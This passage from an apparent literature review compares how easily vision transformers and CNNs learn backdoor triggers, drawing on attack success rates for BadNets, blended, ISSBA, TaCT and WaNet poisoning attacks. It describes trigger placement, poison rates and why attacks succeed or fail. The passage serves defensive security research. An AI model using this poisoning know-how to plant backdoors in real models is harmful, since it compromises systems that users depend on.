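The added vector $Et$ is the same whichever tile the attacker chooses. If the pattern moves by a few pixels within the tile, its pixels are multiplied by different columns of $E$, which produces a different vector. Moving a trigger by a whole tile therefore affects the network much less than moving it by half a tile.

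The faint blend also alters the trigger, since the models are trained with the cartoon at α = 0.02 and tested with it at 0.2. If ViTs generally tolerate changes in a trigger's appearance better than CNNs do, the DeiTs probably failed because they had not learned the cartoon, rather than because the test version was too strong. The comparison is loose, however, since a small square that changes from white to black is very different from a full-size picture that becomes ten times as strong.

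Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, measured displacement directly. They trained a backdoor with the trigger in one place, tested it at $n$ places, and averaged:

$$\text{average ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ASR}_i.$$

For a ViT, $n$ is 196, one for each tile. For a small CNN with three convolutional layers, tested on 32×32 images with a 3×3 trigger, $n$ is 900. The tests used random patterns, either pasted over the pixels or added to them. The last row of the table shows an ordinary BadNets patch, which was tested separately.

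| Network and data | Trigger | Trained position | Step | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 3×3, pasted or added | Centre or corner | 1 pixel | About 10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3×3, pasted | Corner | 1 pixel | 5.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9×9, pasted | Corner | 1 pixel | 7.52 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16×16, added | Centre | 16 pixels | 79.76 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16×16, pasted | Centre | 16 pixels | 99.30 |
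| ViT-Base, four datasets | 16×16 BadNets patch | Fixed | 16 pixels | 1.17 to 14.54 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a patch trigger keeps working far from its trained position in ViTs but not in CNNs, and they attribute this to self-attention. The results differ sharply (99.30% versus 10%), but the rows being compared also differ in much more than the type of network.

The ViT and ResNet-18 tests differ in how far the trigger moved at each step. Liu and colleagues always moved the ViT's trigger by whole tiles, so it stayed aligned with the tile grid. Deng and Zhou's heat maps suggest that a ViT would do worse at the positions in between, which would lower its average. The ViT's trigger is also larger, covering 256 pixels, while ResNet-18's triggers cover 9 and 81 pixels in images of the same size.

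The position where a trigger is trained may matter most. The two high averages come from triggers that Liu and colleagues trained at the centre of the image, but they trained both of ResNet-18's triggers in the top left corner. ViTs also generalise poorly from that corner. An additional trigger trained there worked well only in its own row and column, which contain 27 of the 196 tiles. If it worked perfectly in those tiles and nowhere else, its average would be about 14%. Centre-trained triggers were much less effective in the four corner tiles than elsewhere.

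CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the test images included the target class, the small CNN's 10% average could mean that the trigger had almost no effect away from its trained position. ResNet-18's averages probably cover only the positions that Liu and colleagues plot, which are near the corner, because a trigger that works only within 30 pixels of the corner could not average 7.52% over the whole picture.

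Even with these corrections, the ResNet result is somewhat surprising. A ResNet applies the same filters everywhere and averages over positions before its last layer, so one might expect a trigger to work after being moved. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers, also found that success in CNNs varied with the trigger's position and that some networks seemed to use its absolute location. A trigger in the corner lies beside the padding that a CNN adds around the image, which could help the network detect the trigger's location.

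The BadNets row is the hardest to reconcile with a general difference between the architectures. At its trained position, this patch had an ASR of 97.77% to 99.93%, depending on the dataset. Averaged over all positions on ImageNet, its ASR was only 1.17%, equivalent to complete success in about two of 196 tiles. So a ViT can learn a backdoor that works almost perfectly when the patch is in its trained position but rarely when the patch is moved.

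With an added trigger at the centre, the ViT's average rose from 67.01% to 98.89% as Liu and colleagues increased the size of the perturbation eightfold. They have no matching series for a CNN. The displacement results do support the claim that some triggers work over much more of the image in a ViT than any tested trigger did in a CNN. This concerns how far a backdoor generalises once it is in place, which is separate from how easily the network learns it. A network could learn a trigger easily but respond to it in only one position.

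### Sensitivity to image frequencies

The tiling explains little about the blended trigger, which covers every tile equally. Another possible explanation is spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across it (such as broad areas of light and shade), and high-frequency patterns, which vary quickly (such as edges and fine texture). If ViTs rely less on high frequencies than CNNs do, they might fail to detect a faint trigger made largely of fine detail.

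Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) computed small changes designed to make a trained network misclassify an image, then filtered them to keep only the low or the high frequencies. ViTs were less sensitive than CNNs to the high-frequency changes. Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT reduced this advantage.

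Accuracy on filtered images shows the same tendency. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B classified ordinary ImageNet pictures slightly better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It also beat ResNets on pictures with only low frequencies but fell behind CNNs on pictures with only high ones. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared five ViTs with five CNNs and found that the ViTs generally kept more of their accuracy under Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies.

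The link to backdoors is weaker. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) showed that many common triggers leave high-frequency traces strong enough for a detector to find triggered images 98.50% of the time. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports a frequency-based attack that succeeded more than 91% of the time in all six CNNs tested on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned. Neither result shows that CNNs learn faint high-frequency triggers sooner than ViTs, though one might expect this if CNNs are also more sensitive to high frequencies during training.

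The frequency account also does not predict Yuan and colleagues' table very well. A white square has sharp edges, and therefore high frequencies, yet the DeiTs learned it slightly better than the ResNets did. The square's flat white interior may give a ViT enough low-frequency signal, but the cartoon has large flat areas as well. Doubling α strengthens all the cartoon's frequencies equally, and it raised the DeiTs' ASR from 21% to over 91%, so the DeiTs must be able to detect those frequencies. At most they are less sensitive to them, so that a faint cartoon falls below what they can learn in one epoch.

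Karayalçin and colleagues left an attack with a low-frequency trigger out of their study because its attack success rate was below 5% in all the ViTs available to them. This fits poorly with the simple version of the frequency account, which predicts that such triggers should work well on ViTs, although the trigger may just have been too weak for the amount of training.

*FreqDoor* (2026) at first seems to provide the missing support. It took a backdoored vision-language model, which processes images together with text, and restricted the test trigger to one band of frequencies at a time. The low frequencies gave an ASR of 50.4%, the middle ones 4.0% and the high ones 3.2%. But the low-frequency trigger also changed the image far more. The paper measures similarity to the original by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which was 29.23 decibels for the low band and 47.68 for the high one. That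 difference corresponds to a mean squared change about 70 times as large, because

$$10^{(47.68-29.23)/10} \approx 70.$$

The stronger change could explain the higher ASR whatever its frequency, and there was no CNN for comparison.

A fair test would train both kinds of network on triggers of equal strength that differ only in frequency. Swin would be a useful third case, because *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* found that Swin, Twins and ConViT, three transformers with features borrowed from CNNs, handle high frequencies better than ViT-B. If frequency explains the faint-blend result, Swin should learn the cartoon at α = 0.02 more easily than a DeiT does. If it doesn't, something else is probably the cause.

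### How triggers travel through the layers

Karayalçin and colleagues looked inside backdoored ViTs to see where different triggers take effect. Most of their networks were copies of ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, from the BackdoorBench collection. For each layer $l$, they computed the average difference between the network's internal activations for an image with the trigger, $x_t^l$, and for the same image without it, $x^l$:

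$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum (x_t^l - x^l),$$

where $N$ is the number of image pairs. They call $r^l$ the backdoor direction. Adding it to the activations of a clean image should make the network behave as though the trigger were there.

To check that the direction matters and is not a by-product, they removed it from the network's weights. Across 33 networks in which the attack had worked well, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. Only the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, still worked.

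They then added the direction one layer at a time, either to all the tokens or only to the class token, an extra token that collects information from the others and determines the predicted label. With static triggers, which look the same in every image, adding it to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, while adding it to the class token alone worked only in later layers. This suggests that the network first detects parts of the trigger separately, wherever they appear, and then combines them.

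The subtler triggers, WaNet, ISSBA and BPP (which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image), affected the class token in earlier layers. With ISSBA, the effect appeared around layer 5 or 6, and the pattern was similar across datasets and at poison rates of 5% and 10%. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a model can detect such a disturbance from each token separately, whereas a static trigger requires detectors tied to particular positions. They found the same contrast between BadNets and WaNet in DeiT-S and Swin-S.

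This is direct evidence that a ViT does not process all triggers in the same way, but it groups the triggers differently from Yuan and colleagues' table. The blended Hello Kitty is a static trigger, so it belongs with BadNets. It covers the whole picture, but each tile contains a different piece of the cartoon, and the network has to recognise each piece separately. That may partly explain why a DeiT needs a stronger cartoon or more training. It cannot explain why a ResNet needs less, because Karayalçin and colleagues examined no CNNs, and a ResNet might process static and subtle triggers just as differently.

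## The view that vision transformers are less susceptible

The main evidence that transformers are harder to backdoor comes from small networks trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues included ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny as comparisons in their study of Vim, the recurrent network mentioned earlier. Averaged over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 62.3% for DeiT-tiny and 91.5% for ResNet18. Over 10 attacks on GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic signs, the average was 63.4% for DeiT-tiny and 80.5% for ResNet18.

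Both networks started from random weights because Lee and colleagues had pretrained versions only for ImageNet. They took most of the attacks from Backdoor-ToolBox, a public collection of attack code, and kept its default settings. They poisoned 5% of the training data for WaNet and less than 3% for the other attacks. Each figure is the average of three runs.

The table gives ASR in per cent. The means include WaNet, which the table omits. DeiT-tiny was also less susceptible to that attack. Backdoor-ToolBox has no version of the clean-label attack CLB for GTSRB.

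| Attack | Trigger | Labels of triggered training images | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | DeiT-tiny, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, GTSRB | DeiT-tiny, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Changed | 100 | 99.37 | 100 | 99.98 |
| Blend | Faint full-size picture | Changed | 98.08 | 99.76 | 98.20 | 99.47 |
| Dynamic | Different pattern for each image | Changed | 99.90 | 99.05 | 100 | 99.70 |
| ISSBA | Different faint noise for each image | Changed | 99.93 | 1.40 | 100 | 99.95 |
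| SIG | Faint stripes over the whole image | Correct | 87.66 | 95.44 | 57.17 | 84.99 |
| Refool | Reflection of another picture | Correct | 34.11 | 11.26 | 53.33 | 47.56 |
| CLB | Patch on a distorted image | Correct | 100 | 57.19 | – | – |
| TaCT | Patch | Changed for one source class only | 100 | 24.38 | 99.83 | 10.39 |
| Adaptive patch | Small patches | Some changed, some correct | 99.12 | 74.58 | 42.03 | 2.05 |
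| Adaptive blend | Pieces of a blended picture | Some changed, some correct | 93.34 | 95.85 | 80.07 | 75.76 |
| Mean | | | 91.51 | 62.34 | 80.48 | 63.42 |

### Which attacks produce the gap

DeiT-tiny's mean on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on which attacks the toolbox contains. It averages 97.9% on BadNets, Blend, SIG, Dynamic and the adaptive blend, slightly more than ResNet18's 95.8%. On the other six attacks, it averages 32.7% and ResNet18 averages 87.9%. If the toolbox had contained only BadNets, Blend and SIG, DeiT-tiny would have looked slightly more susceptible than ResNet18.

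ISSBA contributes most to the gap. Without it, the means are 68.4% for DeiT-tiny and 90.7% for ResNet18, and the gap falls from 29 points to 22. With an ASR of 1.40%, DeiT-tiny learned essentially no backdoor. It misclassified about 10% of ordinary images after this attack. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.1% of images would be assigned to the target class without any backdoor. On GTSRB, however, ISSBA reached an ASR of 99.95% on DeiT-tiny.

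All three runs must have failed, because none can have exceeded 4.2% if they average 1.40%. The poison rate may have been just below what DeiT-tiny needed to learn this trigger on CIFAR-10. That is more likely than a mistake in the poisoned data, because ResNet18 learned the trigger almost perfectly, presumably from the same data. Yuan and colleagues' white square had such a threshold on the same architecture, between poison rates of 1% and 2%. If ISSBA behaves similarly, a little more poison could have raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 to the GTSRB level. DeiT-tiny's mean would then have been 71.3%, still 20 points below ResNet18's.

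By the same arithmetic, TaCT's average of 24.38% means that no run exceeded 73.2%, so DeiT-tiny fell well short of ResNet18's 100% every time. The adaptive patch's average of 74.58% is less clear, because two runs near 100% and one near 24% would produce it. CLB's average is also consistent with one success and one complete failure among its runs. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, which would settle this.

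On GTSRB, TaCT accounts for about half the gap. Without it, DeiT-tiny averages 69.3% and ResNet18 78.3%. DeiT-tiny is within a point of ResNet18 on BadNets, Dynamic and ISSBA, and ahead of it on Blend and SIG. Its 28-point lead on SIG is larger than ResNet18's lead in the mean.

### Subtle triggers or difficult labels

One interpretation is that transformers resist subtle triggers. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for Vim, on which Refool and WaNet had low attack success rates. They think this may be because Vim processes an image as patches rather than as a whole. DeiT also processes patches, so the same explanation could apply to it.

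But the results in the table don't divide that way. Blend and SIG are faint triggers, yet DeiT-tiny learned both better than ResNet18 did on both datasets. ISSBA's noise is even fainter, and DeiT-tiny learned it on GTSRB. TaCT and CLB use small patterns similar to those in BadNets, but DeiT-tiny's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 24% with TaCT and 57% with CLB, compared with 99% with BadNets.

The result for Blend also conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that DeiTs barely learned a faint Hello Kitty trigger. They fine-tuned their DeiTs lightly, for only one epoch, and their blend was probably fainter than the toolbox's. Still, the two main experiments in which DeiTs appear resistant differ in which triggers the models resist.

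The labels may better explain the results for TaCT, CLB and the adaptive patch. In BadNets, the trigger always comes with the target label, usually on a picture of something else, so the network can fit those images only by learning the trigger or memorising them one by one. In CLB, the poisoned pictures belong to the target class. The attacker distorts them to make the object harder to recognise, which pushes the network towards using the trigger, but a network that still recognises the object can rely on the trigger less.

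TaCT makes the trigger unreliable on purpose. The attacker puts the patch on images from one source class and relabels them, then puts the same patch on images from other classes and leaves their labels alone. If there are $n_p$ relabelled images and $n_c$ with their true labels, and none of the latter belong to the target class, the patch on its own predicts the target label with probability

$$P(y^* \mid \text{patch}) = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}.$$

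With equal numbers, this is one half. To do better, the network has to learn that the patch matters only on images from the source class. The adaptive attacks also leave some triggered images with their true labels, but they do so to make the poisoned images harder for defences to separate from clean ones.

SIG and the adaptive blend are exceptions. Their labels are also uninformative or mixed, but DeiT-tiny learned both attacks about as well as ResNet18 or better. Both triggers cover a large part of the image, so many tokens contain part of the trigger. DeiT-tiny may have trouble mainly when the trigger is small and the labels make it hard to learn. This pattern comes from sorting a handful of attacks after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. An experimenter could keep the BadNets patch and gradually increase the number of patched images with true labels. If the explanation is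 right, DeiT-tiny's ASR should fall sooner than ResNet18's.

### The underfitting objection

DeiT-tiny may also have seemed robust because it learned less from its training data in general. Without any attack, its clean accuracy was 91.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for ResNet18. On GTSRB, the figures were 94.1% and 97.2%. It made about twice as many errors as ResNet18 on both datasets.

This is to be expected from the set-up. DeiT-tiny has roughly half as many weights as ResNet18, and its attention layers don't favour nearby pixels before training, whereas a CNN's local filters do, which helps when data are scarce. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, a small fraction of the number DeiT's training recipe was designed for.

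A difference of four points in clean accuracy could explain a difference of 29 points in ASR, because the backdoor depends on a small share of the training data. When less than 3% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, fewer than 1,500 training images contain the trigger, so a network that ignored it completely would lose less than three percentage points of training accuracy. A network that fits the training data slightly less well could therefore fail to learn the backdoor at all.

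Results within the CNN family give the objection some support. Lin and colleagues found that, under the same settings, ResNet-50 had both a higher ASR and higher clean accuracy than ResNet-18. They attribute both to the larger network's better features. If a network that learns more from clean images also learns more from poisoned ones, a low ASR can simply result from weak learning.

However, the simplest form of the objection is wrong, because DeiT-tiny does not fit everything less well. On GTSRB, SIG succeeded on 85% of images with DeiT-tiny and only 57% with ResNet18. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to which triggers a network will learn. On CIFAR-10, Vim learned ISSBA almost perfectly, although its clean accuracy was only 83%.

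A narrower objection remains. A small transformer without pretraining may learn obvious patterns as well as a CNN but need more examples to learn patterns that depend on a combination of features, such as a patch and a source class. In that case, the low ASR for TaCT would reflect the amount of data and training, and DeiT-tiny might become as susceptible as ResNet18 with more of either.

Lower test accuracy does not prove underfitting, either. DeiT-tiny might have memorised the training images individually, which would also leave it with a weak backdoor. Its predictions for the poisoned training images could show which happened. If DeiT-tiny assigns those images to the attacker's class but does not do so for new images with the trigger, it has memorised the poison without learning the trigger. If it assigns neither set to the attacker's class, it has underfitted.

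A more direct test of the objection would match the two networks on clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues came close to this on ImageNet, where pretrained DeiT-tiny and ResNet18 had almost equal clean accuracy and DeiT-tiny was more susceptible to BadNets. But the dataset and training regime changed along with the accuracy, so this result does not isolate the effect of underfitting.

### Other studies with a lower success rate on transformers

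*When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks* (Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra, 2025) reports a similar ranking on ImageNet. An all-to-one attack had an ASR of 71.2% on a ViT, 78% on ResNet-18 and 89.8% on ResNet-50. The paper mainly studies VMamba, another alternative to attention, which had the lowest ASR of the four networks at 58%.

A shortage of training images is a less likely explanation for this result, because ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10. But the difference between the ViT and ResNet-18 is only 6.8 points, while the two ResNets differ by 11.8. The transformer's advantage therefore looks small when it is compared only with ResNet-18 and large when it is compared only with ResNet-50. Subramanya and colleagues found the two ResNets in the opposite order. The size of a CNN evidently has no fixed effect on its susceptibility, so it is risky to generalize from one or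 two ResNets to all CNNs.

Lin and colleagues also report a lower ASR for a ViT than for CNNs at the same poison rates. The ViT's ASR was 75.4% with 0.62% of the training set poisoned. On ImageNet, that poison rate is about 8,000 images, or only eight for each of the 1,000 target classes.

This comparison favours the ViT because Lin and colleagues optimised the triggers on a ResNet-18. They attribute the lower ASR to differences between the features that CNNs and transformers compute. A fair comparison would also optimise triggers on a ViT and test both sets on both kinds of network. If each kind resisted the other's triggers equally well, the ViT's apparent robustness would reflect poor transfer of triggers between architectures. The existing result, a 75% success rate with so few poisoned images and triggers made for another architecture, does not suggest strong resistance.

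*Poisoning the Pixels* offers weaker support for this view. It reports that backdoors for semantic segmentation were less reliable in ViT-B and DeiT-S. However, its transformer experiments use BDD100K, a driving-scene dataset, and it concludes that transformers are about as vulnerable overall as conventional segmentation networks. The attacks also worked about as well on Swin-T as on ConvNeXt-T. So if any group here is robust, it is transformers with global attention rather than transformers in general.

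The most striking failures of an attack on transformers occurred when Zhu and colleagues used BadNets to poison 1% of the data for their two smaller ViTs. The smaller of the two, ViT-T/16, has the same token dimension and number of attention heads as DeiT-tiny. Yet when Lee and colleagues poisoned less than 3% of the data, BadNets succeeded on more than 99% of images with DeiT-tiny, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

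Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a clean pretrained network, whereas Lee and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Zhu and colleagues believe that fine-tuning separates what a network learns about clean images from what it learns about the trigger, because it learns the two at different times. This separation might make a backdoor easier to remove, but fine-tuning does not explain why the smaller ViTs failed to learn one at 1%. The largest ViT was fine-tuned in the same way, and the attack worked on it.

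## The view that the architecture family makes little difference

Doan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of network. They fine-tuned two transformers (ViT and DeiT) and three CNNs (VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT) on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64 images. They put the trigger on less than 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class. The table gives the attack success rate for BadNets in per cent.

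| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.47 | 97.82 | 96.95 | 97.17 | 97.09 |
| GTSRB | 96.46 | 95.62 | 91.21 | 94.33 | 94.77 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.02 | 95.77 | 88.57 | 96.16 | 96.94 |
| Mean | 97.65 | 96.40 | 92.24 | 95.89 | 96.27 |

All but one of the 15 results lie between 91% and 98.5%. Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are "at least as vulnerable" as CNNs. They also say the transformers' ASR is above 96% on all datasets, which is true of ViT but not of DeiT.

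ViT has the highest ASR on every dataset and VGG11 the lowest. The other three networks have similar ASRs. DeiT scores slightly higher than ResNet18 and BiT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but on TinyImageNet it is 0.4 points below ResNet18 and 1.2 below BiT.

The CIFAR-10 gaps are probably slightly larger than reported. When Doan and colleagues filtered out the poisoned images and retrained ViT, its ASR was still 10.01%, about the share of test images in each of the ten classes. So they probably counted triggered images that already belonged to the target class as successes. Excluding those images would increase ViT's lead over BiT from 1.4 points to about 1.5.

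### BiT as a control

ViT and VGG11 differ in much more than architecture. ViT is newer and usually has far more pretraining, and its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was 86.5%, compared with 61.9% for VGG11. Any of these differences could affect how well a network learns a trigger.

BiT differs from the transformers in fewer ways than the older convolutional networks do. It is a ResNet enlarged and adapted for pretraining on very large datasets, so its design is still convolutional but its training history is closer to ViT's. Its clean accuracy was within half a point of both transformers' on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but 5 to 7 points lower on TinyImageNet. BiT's mean attack success rate (ASR) is only 0.1 points below DeiT's, whereas it should have been clearly lower than both transformers' if their architecture made them much easier to backdoor.

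ViT leads BiT on all three datasets, by an average of 1.4 points. But it also leads DeiT on all three, by an average of 1.2 points, even though ViT and DeiT have nearly the same architecture.

The networks in this table may not all have had the same pretraining. Doan and colleagues state that the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and leave the details of each to a supplement. This is surprising for VGG11, ResNet18 and DeiT, whose usual public weights come from the ordinary ImageNet, which is about a tenth of the size. ViT and BiT both have standard ImageNet-21k versions, so they are the pair most likely to share pretraining data. If the other three networks used their usual weights, ViT against BiT is the only comparison between the families in this table that holds the pretraining data fixed.

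VGG11 accounts for most of the difference between the family averages. The two transformers average 97.0% and the three CNNs 94.8%, a gap of 2.2 points, but without VGG11 the gap is 0.9 points. Of the ten ways to divide the five networks into a pair and a trio, three give a larger gap than the division into transformers and CNNs, and all three put VGG11 in the pair. The apparent size of the family effect therefore depends on which CNNs are included. In the version published at AAAI in 2023, Doan and colleagues left out the ResNet18 column, so VGG11 is one of only two CNNs and the gap rises to 2.8 points.

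### What near-equal scores can hide

These results might be so close only because the attack was too strong to reveal a difference between the networks. With up to 10% of the images poisoned, a visible patch and changed labels, almost any network that trains properly will learn the trigger. Two networks could differ a lot in how much poison they need and still both end up near 97%. Doan and colleagues report similar results for a single-pixel trigger and for Refool, and their WaNet results were even closer to 100%, but results this high could hide a difference in the same way.

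Their Refool result also depends on relabelling the images that contained the reflection, which made the attack easier. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the Refool images kept their correct labels and the attack was much less successful.

The two families can differ widely when less of the data is poisoned. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with 0.16% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 79.35% on ResNet-50 and 5.10% on a ViT. That is about 2,000 poisoned images, or two for each of the 1,000 target classes. The gap is not a fair measure of the two families, because the triggers came from a CNN. But the same attack worked on about three-quarters of images with the ViT when 0.62% of the data was poisoned, so a network that looks almost immune at one poisoning rate can be quite susceptible at about four times that rate.

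Backdoors with equal attack success rates (ASR) may also work differently. Doan and colleagues removed random tiles from the test images and measured ASR again. With BadNets, ASR fell considerably on ViT even when only a little of the image was missing, but it fell less on VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT. When they shuffled the tiles of images with the Refool trigger, ASR hardly fell on ViT and fell much more on the CNNs. BiT behaved like the other CNNs despite its large-scale pretraining, so such pretraining is unlikely to explain the contrast.

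The result with missing tiles has more than one possible explanation. Removing tiles at random is as likely to delete the trigger from a CNN's input as from a ViT's. A backdoored CNN might keep a high ASR because it still detects the trigger, or because it tends to assign any badly damaged image to the target class. In several experiments the CNNs' ASR rose again as more tiles disappeared, which fits the second explanation better. Doan and colleagues suggest instead that CNNs and their backdoors rely on smaller regions of the image. Whatever the explanation, the architecture family affected the backdoor's response to damage more than its ASR on intact images.

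### Differences within a family

The second argument for this view is that two networks of the same family can differ more than a typical CNN and a typical transformer do. The most extreme example is BadNets on CIFAR-10 in Lee and colleagues' experiment with networks trained from scratch, where the attack success rate was 100% on ResNet18 but 2.5% on MambaOut. Both are CNNs, and they differ by 97.5 points, while ResNet18 and the transformer DeiT-tiny differ by less than one.

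MambaOut consists of gated convolutional blocks. If $X$ is the input to a block, its output is roughly

$$Y = X + \big(\mathrm{Conv}(XW_1) \odot \sigma(XW_2)\big)W_3,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The convolution combines information from neighbouring positions, as in any CNN. The factor $\sigma(XW_2)$ is the gate, which strengthens or weakens the result at each position depending on what the block finds there. Vim has a similar block with a recurrent mechanism added, and Lee and colleagues compared the two to find out what that mechanism does. They conclude that it makes Vim more susceptible. They rank Vim's robustness as comparable to that of ViTs and better than that of CNNs, with gated CNNs as the exception.

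A success rate of 2.5% means MambaOut learned almost nothing about the trigger. The gate might have helped MambaOut suppress the patch, but a training failure is at least as likely, because BadNets is one of the easiest attacks to learn and both of the other networks learned it almost perfectly. If the figure is an average of three runs, like Lee and colleagues' other figures, no run exceeded 7.5%, so any training failure affected all three. A training recipe that suits MambaOut badly could have caused this.

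Training MambaOut on more poisoned data would help decide between these explanations. If it then learned the trigger, as Zhu and colleagues' two small ViTs did at a higher dose, its 2.5% would suggest that this CNN needs more poison to learn the trigger rather than that it resists patches in general.

The view that the architecture family makes little difference also has support that doesn't depend on MambaOut. In Subramanya and colleagues' HTBA results, the attack success rate for VGG16 was much closer to that for ViT-Base than to that for ResNet50, and the rates were too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to explain the similarity.

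VGG's rank among the CNNs also varies between studies. It had the lowest ASR in Doan and colleagues' experiment but the highest of the three CNNs on Subramanya and colleagues' patch attacks. *SoK* also describes a comparison in which VGG always had a higher ASR than the other CNNs, including when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared three CNNs (VGG19, a ResNet18 variant and ConvNeXt-tiny) and found that BadNets was strongest on VGG19. Attacks whose trigger changes from image to image were weaker on VGG19, and the blended trigger worked about equally well on all three. A study that used VGG as its only CNN could therefore make CNNs look easy or hard to backdoor, depending on the attack and the training.

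Some of the variation among transformers has little to do with architecture. *BadRes* attributes the weaker effect of BadNets on BEiT to BEiT's pretraining, in which the network learns to deal with hidden tiles. It also found both BadNets and the blended trigger weaker on DeiT, which learns partly from another network's outputs. BEiT and DeiT are built from much the same layers as ViT, so the three differ mainly in how they were trained. If training recipes can change ASR this much among similar transformers, they could also produce a gap between a transformer and a CNN.

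The architecture family can affect ASR even if ASR varies widely within each family. Men are taller than women on average, even though heights vary more among men than the two averages differ. Subramanya and colleagues' patch attacks show this pattern, with ASR varying widely among the CNNs but higher for both transformers than for any CNN. When the spread is this wide, knowing a network's family does little to predict its ASR, and an average over two or three networks is a poor estimate for the whole family.

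### Swin and ConvNeXt

Comparisons of ConvNeXt and Swin come closer to isolating the effect of the architecture family. ConvNeXt is a ResNet modified to use many of the design choices that made Swin successful, but it keeps the convolutions. The smallest versions, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, each have 28 or 29 million weights and a similar arrangement of layers. Apart from how they combine information across the image, they differ much less than ViT and VGG11 do.

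*Poisoning the Pixels* found that backdoors for semantic segmentation worked about equally well on these two networks, but it used a strong attack. The attacker trains a surrogate network meant to resemble the victim's architecture, optimises the trigger on it, and chooses pairs of classes that the surrogate already treats as similar. In principle, matching the surrogate to the victim avoids the bias in Lin and colleagues' comparison. But optimising the trigger and choosing easy pairs could also bring the attack's success rate close to its maximum on both networks, hiding a difference that a plain patch would reveal.

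*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports consistent results for ConvNeXt and ViTs in a different setting, model merging, where someone combines the weights of several fine-tuned networks into one. An attacker contributes a backdoored network, and the backdoor may survive the merge. The study treats the backdoor as a difference between two sets of weights,

$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}},$$

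and examines what happens when this difference enters the merged network. Its main findings held for both ConvNeXt and ViT-L-14, a large ViT with 14×14 tiles.

*Backdoor Vectors* emphasises a difference between two transformers. ViT-L-14, which has 14×14-pixel tiles, was more robust to optimised triggers than ViT-B-32, a smaller network with 32×32 tiles. The paper suggests that small tiles may help, because it is hard to optimise a strong trigger smaller than 14×14 pixels. A trigger that fills one tile has 1,024 pixels on ViT-B-32 but only 196 on ViT-L-14. This would also explain why the larger network was safer here, even though Zhu and colleagues found the largest of their three ViTs, all with 16×16 tiles, the most susceptible at 1% poison. Since merging can weaken a backdoor after training, neither result from *Backdoor Vectors* measures how easily a network learns one from poisoned data.

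The clearest recent evidence against this view comes from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which ran the same attacks on ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small. The attack success rate dropped substantially on ViT-Small for WaNet and for BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. Doan and colleagues had found that WaNet almost always succeeded on both of the transformers they tested, so ViTs do not resist it under all conditions.

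The same study ranked eight attacks by how strongly they disturb a network's features and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of attacks that two networks put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. It was 0.73 between ResNet18 and VGG16, which means that they agreed on about 86% of the pairs. Between ResNet18 and ViT-Small it was 0.35, or agreement on about 68%. The two CNNs therefore resemble each other more than ResNet18 resembles the ViT, as one would expect if the family mattered.

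The failed attacks partly explain that lower agreement, since a backdoor that a network barely learned will hardly disturb its features. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* warns against treating such small disturbances as evidence of stealth, and it compares architectures only to check its main results. Because it tests one transformer and two CNNs, it also cannot show whether the low success rates are typical of transformers or specific to ViT-Small.

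## How pretraining and fine-tuning change the ranking

Three studies tested WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, on both kinds of network, and each produced a different ranking. Subramanya and colleagues got a higher ASR on ViT-Base than on ResNet50. Doan and colleagues got nearly 100% on every network. Lee and colleagues got 94.5% on ResNet18 but only 27.4% on DeiT-tiny. Each study also used a different training regime, which may explain some of the disagreement.

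| | Subramanya's regime: frozen backbone | Doan's regime: fine-tuning | Lee's regime: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ASR (%) | ViT-Base 41.8 | DeiT 99.99 | DeiT-tiny 27.4 |
| CNN, ASR (%) | ResNet50 32.2 | ResNet18 99.92 | ResNet18 94.5 |
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Share of training images poisoned | 0.05% | Under 10% | 5% |
| Source classes | One | All | All |

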